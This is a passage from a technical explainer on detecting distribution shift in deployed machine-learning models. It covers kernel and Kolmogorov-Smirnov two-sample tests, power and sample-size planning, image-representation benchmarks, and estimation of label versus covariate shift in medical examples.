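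|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means along the known direction | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Squared distance between means | 80 | 710 | 80 | 710 |
| Each coordinate, with Bonferroni | 37 | 58 | 360 | 19,000 |

In the original experiment, where only one coordinate shifts, separate tests would have needed far fewer points than the MMD. If the same shift is spread over 10,000 coordinates, each moves by 0.01 standard deviations, and separate tests need about 26 times as many points as a test based on the squared distance. Separate tests are therefore better suited to a team that expects single sensors to fail than to one that expects gradual changes in everything.

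### Shifts that leave the mean unchanged

The bound covers only shifts in the mean. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) works out which other differences a kernel test can detect when the dimension d and the total number of points N grow together. It considers kernels that depend only on the distance between two points, with a lengthscale of the same order as the median distance. If N grows more slowly than √d, tests with these kernels mainly detect differences in the means and in the total variance, summed over all coordinates. Suppose P and Q have the same mean and every coordinate has variance 1 in P, while in Q half the coordinates have variance 1.5 and half have 0.5. The total variance is the same, so the power stays near the false-alarm rate.

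When N grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^1.5, the tests can also detect differences in covariance, that is, in the coordinates' variances and the correlations between them. If P and Q differ only in third or higher moments, such as skewness, N must grow at least as fast as d^1.5. If their first four moments agree, N must grow at least as fast as d^3.5. Yan and Zhang derive these results by expanding the kernel as a series in the squared distance. The later terms depend on higher moments and shrink quickly as d grows, so separating them from noise takes more data.

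These are rates of growth, so they do not give a sample size for a particular dataset. They also do not apply directly to a deep kernel, which first reduces the data to a few learned features.

### Two power curves from real data

Liu and colleagues measured the deep kernel's power at different sample sizes on two datasets from the previous section: the real and generated digits, and the four-feature physics data. The physics data are records of particle collisions, and the test compares a process that produces Higgs bosons with one that does not. Physicists already knew that the four features contain little information about whether a Higgs boson was produced.

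| Number of samples | Power, real against generated digits | Power, Higgs data |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.555 | – |
| 400 | 0.996 | – |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 2,000 | – | 0.304 |
| 5,000 | – | 0.699 |
| 8,000 | – | 0.952 |
| 10,000 | – | 1.000 |

At 1,000 samples, the test always detected the generated digits but detected the Higgs shift in only 11% of runs. A formula based on dimension alone would predict the opposite order, since each digit has hundreds of pixels. How P and Q differed mattered far more than their dimension. Liu and colleagues found another hard case in a simulation with two Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, where P and Q differed only in the covariance of one pair of coordinates. With 4,000 samples, the deep kernel detected the shift in 66% of runs.

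The choice of test also affects the curve. On the digits, a Gaussian kernel with an optimised lengthscale reached a power of only 0.894 at 1,000 samples, which is lower than the deep kernel reached with fewer than half as many. However, the table leaves out the separate data on which Liu and colleagues trained the deep kernel, so the deep kernel used more samples in total than the table shows.

### A large reference sample and a small deployment sample

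The calculations so far assumed equal sample sizes. In monitoring, a team may have 50,000 reference points and only a few hundred from this week. With n reference and m deployment points, the variance of each coordinate of X̄ − Ȳ is 1/n + 1/m instead of 2/n. The sample-size formula still holds if n is replaced by the harmonic mean of n and m, 2/(1/n + 1/m). At d = 100, a test with equal samples needs 70 points in each. If the reference sample is ten times as large as the deployment sample, the test needs 39 deployment points. With an unlimited reference sample it needs 35, so extra reference data can at best halve the number of new points needed.

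Methods for learning a kernel had mostly assumed equal sample sizes, so analysts had to discard reference data. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, derived how the MMD estimate varies when the sizes differ and used this to construct a training objective that uses all the data. They write that an unlimited second sample reduces the variance by up to a factor of two. But their own scaling implies that the standard deviation under the null hypothesis halves, rather than the variance, which agrees with the calculation above.

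In the CIFAR-10.1 experiment, the method trained a deep kernel on 1,000 images from that dataset and 1,000 to 8,000 from CIFAR-10. One version of the test then used images from the two datasets in the same proportion as in training, and the other used equal numbers.

| CIFAR-10 images per CIFAR-10.1 image | Power, unequal test samples | Power, equal test samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.614 |
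| 2 | 0.883 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.821 |

The difference in the first row is within the standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08. In the lower rows, power rises in both columns because the kernel has more training data. It rises faster with unequal samples because the test also uses the extra images. The number of CIFAR-10.1 images was the same throughout.

### Learning from related shifts

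When deployment data are too scarce to train a kernel, data from similar comparisons can help. In *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a separate deep kernel on each of many related pairs of distributions. For a new pair, their best method learns only one weight per existing kernel instead of all the parameters of a network, so a small training sample is enough.

They built the related pairs from labelled CIFAR-10 training images and then compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, using 100 images per set for training and 900 for testing. The weighted kernels had a power of 0.973, against 0.418 for an ordinary deep kernel. Part of this gain came from the additional CIFAR-10 images, since an ordinary deep kernel given the same images but not the related pairs reached 0.745. With 200 test images, the weighted kernels reached only 0.277, so a good kernel still needs enough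 test data.

For a deployed model, the related pairs could come from shifts the team has already recorded, such as those between hospitals or seasons. The permutation test still limits false alarms, but the method is more sensitive to differences like those in its training pairs and may be weak at detecting a new kind of shift.

### Planning a power study

No general sample size exists, so a team has to estimate one for its own data before deployment. It should first choose the smallest shift that would matter, such as a rise in flu from 5% to 20% of patients, or a new scanner that supplies a tenth of the images. If labelled data are available, the team can find this shift by increasing a simulated shift step by step until the model's accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

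For a single yes-or-no feature, a formula is enough. In the flu example from the introduction, the share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 24%, and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs about 215 patients per sample for 80% power. For images or many features at once, the team needs a simulation:

1. Divide held-out data into two separate pools and apply the chosen shift to one of them, by resampling patients or altering images.
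2. Draw a reference sample of the size that will be available in use and a deployment sample of m points, then run the complete test, including any training of a kernel.
3. Repeat this several hundred times. The share of rejections is the estimated power at m.
4. Increase m until the power reaches the target, for example 80%.

With 500 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The pools should be much larger than the samples, because otherwise the repetitions reuse the same points and the result depends on which points the pool contains. The team should also run the simulation without a shift, to check that the test rejects in no more than about 5% of runs. If the data are video frames or repeated visits by the same patients, the team should draw and shuffle whole videos, or all of a patient's visits together.

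Several forms of shift of similar importance are worth simulating, such as a large change in one feature, a small change in many, and a change in correlation only. m must be large enough to detect the hardest of these. A clinic that sees 40 new patients a day and needs an m of 400 would wait ten days after a shift begins for a full sample. If that is too long, the team can enlarge the reference sample, accept that it will only detect larger shifts, or reduce each input to a few informative numbers before testing.

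## Altered digits and photographs: testing on reduced representations

Dimension reduction replaces each input with a short list of numbers before the test. This makes many shifts easier to detect, but the list can leave out the part of the data that changed. Rabanser and colleagues compared eight representations of images. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10 in known ways and counted how often the test detected a shift with each representation.

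In each run they split the images at random into training, validation and test sets. The validation images, 10,000 in each collection, served as the reference sample, and they altered only the test images. They used these alterations:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.
- Random rotations, translations and zooms in three strengths. The weakest version rotates images by up to 10° and the strongest by up to 90°.
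- Adversarial changes, which move each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
- Removal of images from class 0, which contains the zeros in MNIST and the airplanes in CIFAR-10.
- Two combinations. One adds class removal to medium rotations, translations and zooms. The other keeps only images from class 0 and applies the same medium changes to some of them.

This gives ten kinds of shift. Each affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, except class removal, which affected those percentages of class 0. The deployment samples contained between 10 and 10,000 images, and the significance level was 0.05. With two collections, three percentages and five random splits, each kind of shift had 30 runs at each sample size.

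### Eight representations and their tests

The simplest representation is the raw image, with 784 numbers for a digit and 3,072 for a photograph. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 of these directions, called components, which explain about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

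Sparse random projection also gives 32 numbers, but it requires no training. Each number is a sum of randomly chosen pixels with random signs. A pixel enters a given sum with probability 1/√D, where D is the number of pixels, so a sum contains about 28 pixels of a digit or 55 of a photograph. (The formula in the paper has 1/√D where it needs √D, which would make some probabilities larger than 1.)

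An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses an image to 32 numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Rabanser and colleagues tested the 32 numbers from a trained encoder and from an untrained one, whose random weights make it a kind of nonlinear random projection.

Two further representations come from a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes. Its last step, the softmax, turns the class scores z₁, …, z₁₀ into probabilities that add up to 1:

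probability of class c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

Testing a deployed model's outputs for shift is called black-box shift detection because it requires no access to the model's inner layers. Rabanser and colleagues tested both the ten softmax outputs and the hard prediction, which gives only the most probable class. The eighth representation was the output of a domain classifier, a network trained to tell reference images from deployment images, as in the classifier tests on CIFAR-10.1.

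The choice of test depended on the form of the representation. They used a chi-squared test on the class counts for hard predictions and a binomial test on held-out accuracy for the domain classifier. For the other six representations, they tried both a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number, with a Bonferroni correction, and a single MMD test on all the numbers together. They ran the MMD tests on at most 1,000 deployment images because the computation grows with the square of the sample size.

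Seldon's *Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the software library Alibi Detect, recommends fitting any reduction that must be trained on the training data and keeping a separate reference sample for the test. If principal components are fitted to the reference sample, they partly follow its chance variation. New images from the same distribution do not share that variation, so the test can falsely detect a shift. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting every reduction on the training set.

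### Detection rates

The table gives the share of runs in which each test detected the shift, averaged over all simulated shifts, for four deployment sample sizes.

| Representation | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
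| Trained autoencoder | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Random projection | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Principal components | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Hard predictions | Chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Trained autoencoder | MMD | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 | – |
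| Principal components | MMD | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.55 | – |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Random projection | MMD | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 | – |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

Separate tests on the softmax outputs did best overall. They reached a detection rate of 0.47 with 50 images, while separate tests on the raw pixels needed 500. The Bonferroni correction explains only part of this difference. With 100 deployment images and a very large reference sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap D must be about 0.17 to be significant for one of ten outputs, and about 0.24 for one of 3,072 pixel values. The stricter threshold requires about twice as many images, so most of the tenfold difference must come from what the outputs measure.

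The domain classifier did poorly on small samples because it must learn how the two sets of images differ. It trains on only half of the images, so it has very few deployment examples to learn from when the sample contains ten. Hard predictions omit the label classifier's confidence. If noise lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.60, the prediction is still "cat" and the number of "cat" predictions does not change.

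Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the correction. On the softmax outputs, the separate tests did much better (0.70 against 0.50 at 1,000 images), probably because most softmax outputs are close to 0. If noise raises the probability of "ship" from 0.0001 to 0.001 in most pictures, D can be large, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test depends only on the order of the values. The same change barely affects the distances between the lists of outputs, which MMD depends on.

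### Easy and hard shifts

Detection depended heavily on the kind of shift. For each kind, the next table shows the results of separate tests on the softmax outputs at four sample sizes. It also shows the results of the best MMD test, which used the untrained autoencoder, at 1,000 images.

| Shift | Softmax, 20 | Softmax, 200 | Softmax, 1,000 | Softmax, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
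| Weak noise | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Strong noise | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak rotation, translation and zoom | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Strong rotation, translation and zoom | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial changes | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
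| Class 0 removed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Class 0 removed, medium image changes | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Only class 0, medium image changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tests on the softmax outputs detected strong image changes in half of the runs with only 20 images, but detected class removal in just 7% of runs with 200. Class removal is hard to detect because it changes the distribution of each output only slightly. If the classifier is accurate, about 10% of the reference images get a high probability for class 0. Removing the whole class reduces that share to zero, so D is about 0.10 for this output. The shares of the other nine classes rise only from 10% to 11%. Removing half of class 0 gives a D of about 0.05, and removing a tenth gives 0.01.

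With 10,000 reference images, the corrected test requires a D of about 0.12 at 200 deployment images, 0.08 at 500, 0.06 at 1,000 and 0.025 at 10,000. It should therefore detect complete removal of the class from about 500 images and removal of half the class from somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, but miss removal of a tenth even at 10,000. The observed detection rates fit this well, at 33% for 500 images and 70% for 10,000, close to one third and two thirds of the runs.

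By the same reasoning, if only a tenth of the images are altered, D is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many images. Averaged over the kinds of shift, tests on the softmax outputs detected 64% of shifts with 100 images when every image was altered. When only 10% were altered, the tests needed 10,000 images to detect 66%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be better suited to such cases.

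### Why the outputs work well, and when they fail

A classifier usually gives nearly all the probability to one class when it receives a familiar image. Noise or rotation makes the image harder to recognise and spreads the probability over several classes, which changes the distribution of many outputs. The outputs also leave out much of the variation in backgrounds and lighting that makes a shift in the pixels hard to detect. When only the class frequencies change, the distribution of the predictions generally changes too, and the next section derives the conditions for this. The method also requires little extra computation, since a team that has deployed a classifier already has the outputs.

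However, the benchmark favours this method. Nearly all of its shifts make objects harder to recognise or change how often the classes occur, and the adversarial images are designed to change the classifier's outputs. One can easily construct a shift that the outputs do not reflect.

Suppose each image has two pixels, a and b, and belongs to class 1 if a = 1 and to class 0 otherwise. Half of the reference images are (1, 0) and half are (0, 0). A classifier that predicts class 1 whenever a + b is at least 1 gets all of them right. In deployment, half of the images are (0, 1) and half are (0, 0). The sum is still 1 for half of the images and 0 for the other half, so the classifier's outputs have exactly the same distribution as before. A test on the outputs will raise an alarm no more often than when there is no shift, however many images it uses. Yet a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on either pixel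 would give a D of about 0.5. Accuracy also falls from 100% to 50%, because the classifier assigns the (0, 1) images to class 1 when they belong to class 0, although the rule linking images to classes has not changed.

The same can happen with any reduction that gives different inputs the same values. For example, 32 principal components of a photograph do not reflect changes in the remaining 3,040 directions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this problem but suspected that shifts which leave the representation's distribution unchanged would be extremely rare unless an adversary designed them.

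Real shifts in medical images can come close to this case. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared tests on softmax outputs with MMD tests on features from image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. When they changed the proportion of female patients in a chest X-ray dataset, tests on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected the shift in less than 5% of runs, no more than chance would produce. They also changed the mix of scanners in a mammogram dataset. With 250 examinations, tests on the outputs detected 25% of these shifts, while tests on the features detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

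The results were reversed when the frequency of the disease changed, with tests on the softmax outputs doing better than all the feature-based tests. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, running one test for each softmax output and one MMD test on the features, with a Bonferroni correction over all of them. For a four-class model such as their breast density classifier, this means five tests at a level of 0.01 each. They recommend taking the features from encoders trained without labels, because the features of a diagnostic classifier mainly describe what matters for its own task.

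### Detected shifts that do no harm

The difference between the training and test sixes in MNIST, described in the introduction, is a harmless shift. Rabanser and colleagues found it by running their tests on the original split and then looking at the images that the domain classifier assigned to the test set with the most confidence. Many were sixes. This shift does not distort the benchmark's main results, because those runs used new random splits.

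COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, provides a larger shift that is also harmless. Rabanser and colleagues used views from 0° to 175° as reference data and views from 180° to 355° as deployment data. The tests clearly detected this shift, and detected none when the angles were mixed at random. But the classifier recognised the objects about as well from the new angles.

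Rabanser and colleagues proposed a check that uses a few labels to distinguish harmful from harmless shifts. A domain classifier ranks the deployment images by how confidently it assigns them to the deployment sample. An expert labels the top-ranked images, and the analyst compares these labels with the model's predictions. If the model is much less accurate on these images than on reference data, the analyst classifies the shift as harmful. The researchers report that the check separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments and needed one label for every 100 to 1,000 images.

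This check gives a biased estimate of accuracy because it deliberately selects unusual images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are corrupted and the model gets all of them wrong. If they take the first 100 places in the ranking, the measured accuracy is 0%, although overall accuracy has fallen by only about one percentage point. The check can also miss errors. If a new camera prints the date on some images, the domain classifier may rank those first, and the model may classify them correctly while failing on blurred images further down. Labelling 100 randomly chosen images gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the accuracy is 90%. The ranking is more useful for finding out what changed than for estimating accuracy.

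*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a later article co-written by Rabanser, treats harmless shifts as a central problem. It argues that two-sample tests on unlabelled data cause false alarms because they respond to changes that do not affect the model. A false alarm here means that the test correctly detects a difference between the distributions but the model is still accurate, so it is not a type I error.

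### Reproductions and software libraries

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, repeated part of the benchmark. They reproduced separate tests on pixels, separate tests on random projections, and MMD. Averaged over the sample sizes, their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the method. The two largest differences, both about 0.14, were for random projections, and the one at 1,000 images remains largely unexplained. They did not repeat the tests on softmax outputs or the domain classifier, so they did not check the benchmark's main finding.

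They also reported results for each image collection separately, and these differed greatly in ways the averages hide. At 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined change of images and classes on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, neither kind of Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected any adversarial shift, and MMD detected 7%, since such changes barely affect the distribution of single pixels. MMD detected class removal in 60% of runs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The average, about 43%, is close to the 40% that Rabanser and colleagues reported for softmax outputs, so softmax outputs had no clear advantage for detecting class removal at this sample size.

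The same three tests failed on Trendyol's own data, a table with about 137.5 million rows. Pullu and colleagues added an artificial label to the table, from a certain point on changed how it depended on the other columns, and compared successive windows with a fixed reference sample. All three tests raised alarms in at least 98% of the windows without an artificial change.

For the separate tests on each column, the team traced the problem to two columns of identification numbers. They had used the first rows of the reference table and of each window instead of drawing rows at random. This produced a D of about 0.20 in the identification columns whether or not the label had changed, while the artificial change produced only 0.06. The samples did differ, but at least partly because of how the team had drawn them. They have not yet tested whether random sampling or removing these columns would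 be enough to fix the problem.

A faster version of MMD did better. It approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random waves, so its computation time grows in proportion to the number of rows rather than its square. With a threshold based on windows before the change, it raised alarms in 80% of the windows with strong changes and 3% of those without. The 3% is somewhat optimistic because some of those windows were also used to set the threshold. When the change affected fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the test detected nothing.

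Tests with the same name can also behave differently in different software. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) compared Evidently AI, NannyML and Alibi Detect, which all offer a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It warns that results can differ because the libraries may prepare the data, compute the statistic or set the threshold differently. For example, if the smallest of 32 p-values is 0.01, a library that tests each feature at 0.05 reports a shift, but one that applies the Bonferroni correction does not. Almansour and Tonguz timed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on their aerial photographs and found that it ran faster in Alibi Detect than in NannyML on the same kind of processor.

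Even a standard correction can give a false-alarm rate well below the chosen level. Seldon notes that when features depend on one another, the rate can be up to d times too low, where d is the number of features. For example, a two-class classifier has softmax outputs p and 1 − p, so the tests on them give the same result. The Bonferroni correction runs each test at 0.025, so the overall false-alarm rate is 0.025 instead of 0.05, and the procedure loses some power.

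Pullu and colleagues measured the actual false-alarm rate of two of their methods, using 60 pairs of samples without a shift at each sample size. The rate for the faster MMD with a permutation test was compatible with 5% at every size. The other method projects the data onto random directions and compares the average distance between the samples with a fixed threshold of 0.05. It raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of the comparisons, because the threshold was a distance rather than a significance level and so did not limit the false-alarm rate.

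## Changing disease prevalence: label shift and covariate shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces a test on a model's predictions with a hypothetical example. A hospital trains a model in August to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of new patients. Then, one week in January, it predicts pneumonia in 5% of them. The model is the same as in August, so the X-rays must have changed. But the hospital doesn't know how many patients now have pneumonia, or whether the model's probabilities are still right.

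If the change is a label shift, the hospital can answer both questions from unlabelled X-rays by first estimating the new prevalence, the share of patients with the disease.

### From predicted frequencies to true ones

Write ŷ for the class that the model predicts. The prediction depends only on the input x, so if p(x|y) stays the same, the probability of each prediction given the true class also stays the same. The frequencies of the predictions in deployment are therefore

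q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the true classes y. The hospital can count the predictions on the left, and it can estimate the rates p(ŷ|y) from labelled reference data that it kept out of training. Only the new label frequencies q(y) are unknown. With k classes, this gives k linear equations for k unknowns. The rates form a k × k table called the confusion matrix, C, and if C is invertible the equations have exactly one solution. Lipton and colleagues call the method black-box shift estimation. It works even for an inaccurate or biased model, as long as C is invertible.

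For a single disease, let π be the prevalence, s the sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the model flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients that it flags). The model flags a share r = sπ + f(1 − π) of all patients, so

π = (r − f)/(s − f)

At a prevalence of 10%, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 17% of patients. If it flags 31% in deployment, the prevalence is now (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. In the pneumonia case, Lipton and colleagues suspected that the true prevalence was above the predicted 5%. The formula also gives a higher prevalence, about 6.2% if the model detects 80% of cases and about 9.9% if it detects only half.

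The ratio w(y) = q(y)/p(y) is the weight of class y. Here the weights are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for ill patients and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient whose old probability of disease was p now has the probability

3p/(3p + 0.78(1 − p))

A score of 0.50 should therefore become about 0.79. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the model, giving each ill patient a weight of 3 and each healthy one a weight of 0.78. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar prefer the formula because retraining large neural networks with weights tends to work less well than expected.

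The estimate is more precise when the gap between s and f is larger. With 1,000 new patients, the flagged share of 31% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by the gap of 0.7 gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the prevalence. With a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 20%, it would be 6.9 points. Adding unlabelled patients cannot remove the uncertainty in s and f, because these are estimated from labelled data. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) proves that no method's squared error can shrink faster than one over the smaller of the labelled and unlabelled sample sizes.

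Chance can also push the estimate outside the possible range. If the model flags only 8% of a small batch, the formula gives a prevalence of −2.9%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

### When testing the predictions is enough

Lipton and colleagues prove that the label frequencies have changed if and only if the prediction frequencies have. The proof assumes that the shift is a label shift, that every class in deployment also occurs in the reference data, and that C is invertible. Let p and q be the vectors of old and new label frequencies. The old and new prediction frequencies are then Cp and Cq. If p = q, then Cp = Cq. Conversely, if Cp = Cq, then C(p − q) = 0, and because C is invertible, p = q.

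A test for label shift therefore only has to compare predictions. In the example, a little over 140 patients per sample are enough to detect the change from 17% to 31% with 80% power at the 0.05 level. With the true diagnoses, the test would compare 10% with 30% and need about 62 per sample, so the model's errors more than double the sample size. With a more accurate model, the test would need fewer patients. When Lipton and colleagues removed half of the fives from part of the MNIST digits, a test on a small network's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the pixels and nearly as much as a test on the true labels.

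Each of the three assumptions can fail:

- A model may be unable to distinguish flu from COVID-19 and respond to both in the same way. C is then not invertible, and if flu cases fall while COVID-19 cases rise by the same number, the predictions do not change. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or using the predicted probabilities, which may still differ between them.
- A new disease may appear that is missing from the reference data. If the model happens to flag 17% of these patients, the overall rate stays at 17% however many of them arrive.
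- The disease may start to look different. If prevalence rises to 30% but a new strain lowers the sensitivity to 33%, the model flags 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 17% of patients, as before.

None of these failures causes false alarms, because if P equals Q, the predictions have the same distribution in both samples, whatever the model. A change in the predictions therefore always means that the inputs have changed, but it implies a change in prevalence only under the label-shift assumption. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows why this assumption matters, since its statistic detects a change in label frequencies when p(x|y) is fixed but concept shift when p(x) is fixed.

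### The same alarm from older patients

Now suppose a model uses only the patient's age and flags everyone over 75. Its error rates are the same as before, because 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones are over 75. A clinic for the elderly closes nearby, and the share of patients over 75 rises from 17% to 31%. The risk at each age does not change, and neither does the mix of ages among patients over 75 or among the younger patients. This is a covariate shift, and the model again flags 31% of patients.

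Before the shift, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of unflagged patients were ill. These risks still hold and 31% of patients are now flagged, so the prevalence is now 0.31 × 0.47 + 0.69 × 0.024, or about 16%.

| | Reference | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Prevalence | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 47% | 77% | 47% |
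| Other patients who are ill | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Correct probability for a score of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The label-shift correction would nearly double the estimated prevalence and raise a correct score of 0.50 to 0.79. If the hospital treats patients whose score is at least 0.60, it would then treat patients whose true risk is as low as 28%. But if it left the scores alone during an outbreak, patients with a score of 0.50 would go untreated at a true risk of 79%. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, describe the general problem that several assumptions can fit the same data and call for different responses.

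To settle this case, the hospital can confirm the diagnoses of a few randomly chosen flagged patients and test whether the share who are ill is still 47%. If the share is actually 77%, the test needs about 25 patients to reach 80% power. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops a test for diagnoses that arrive one at a time. This test checks a correction that the hospital has already proposed, for example from knowledge of an outbreak. It does not estimate the shift, unlike methods such as Lipton and colleagues'.

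### Causal direction

Without labels, the hospital has to decide between label shift and covariate shift from what it knows about the cause of the change. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) distinguishes models that predict an effect from its causes from models that predict a cause from its effects. A disease causes its symptoms. When more people catch pneumonia, the process by which it produces a cough or a shadow on the lung need not change, so p(y) can change while p(x|y) stays the same. Age, in contrast, is a cause of disease. When more old people arrive, the effect of age on the body need not change, so p(x) can change while p(y|x) stays the same. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states the general principle that one should expect a conditional distribution to stay the same only in the direction from cause to effect.

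This is only a guide, because how patients reach the hospital also matters. Suppose the hospital starts sending people with mild symptoms to a walk-in clinic. The remaining patients are sicker on average, but patients with the same symptoms have the same risk of disease as before. This is a covariate shift, even though the disease causes the symptoms. Most diagnostic models also use both causes and effects of disease as inputs, such as age and cough. Lipton and colleagues add that if an unobserved factor influences both the inputs and the label, neither the label shift nor the covariate shift assumption holds.

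### What unlabelled data can rule out

Under label shift, the density ratio of the inputs must have the form

q(x)/p(x) = Σ w(y) p(y|x)

In the outbreak example, an input with risk r becomes 3r + 0.78(1 − r) times as common. A test can check whether the unlabelled data fit this form for some pair of weights in place of 3 and 0.78. If no weights fit, the shift is not a pure label shift.

Covariate shift places no such restriction on the ratio. Whatever the new distribution of inputs, each input that occurred in the reference data could still have the same risk as before, so unlabelled data cannot reject covariate shift. If the ratio fits the label-shift form, no amount of unlabelled data can decide between label shift and covariate shift.

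The check also depends on how much detail the test uses. A test on yes-or-no predictions can reject label shift only if the model flags clearly less than 10% or more than 80% of patients, because any rate in between is consistent with some prevalence. A test on exact ages can reject label shift even within that range, because label shift changes how common each age is according to its risk. After the clinic closed, every age over 75 became 1.82 times as common. Under label shift, an age with a risk of 0.3 would have become 1.44 times as common, and one with a risk of 0.7 about 2.33 times.

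Vaz and colleagues turned this idea into a test on the model's scores. For each candidate prevalence, the test mixes the scores of ill and healthy reference patients in that proportion and computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap D between the mixture and the deployment scores. The test statistic is the smallest D across all candidate prevalences. To find how large this statistic can be by chance, the analyst simulates many datasets that obey the label-shift assumption at the estimated prevalence and recomputes the statistic for each one.

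In one simulation by Vaz and colleagues, reference scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones, and prevalence rises from 20% in the reference data to 60% in deployment. They varied the mean for healthy patients in deployment. The test rejected in about 5% of runs when this mean stayed at 0 and usually had high power when it moved, but it had almost no power when the mean reached 2. All deployment scores then follow the distribution for ill patients, so a prevalence of 100% fits them perfectly, even though 40% of the patients are healthy.

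Lipton and colleagues propose a similar check with the MMD. The analyst reweights the labelled reference data using the estimated weights, then compares it with the deployment data. Under label shift, the two should differ only because of sampling error and error in the weights.

### Expectation-maximisation and calibrated scores

An older method uses the model's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no predictions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the new label frequencies by expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between two steps:

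1. Correct every deployment patient's probability with Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the prevalence. The first estimate is the reference prevalence.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all patients. This average is the new estimate, and the procedure returns to step 1 until the estimate stops changing.

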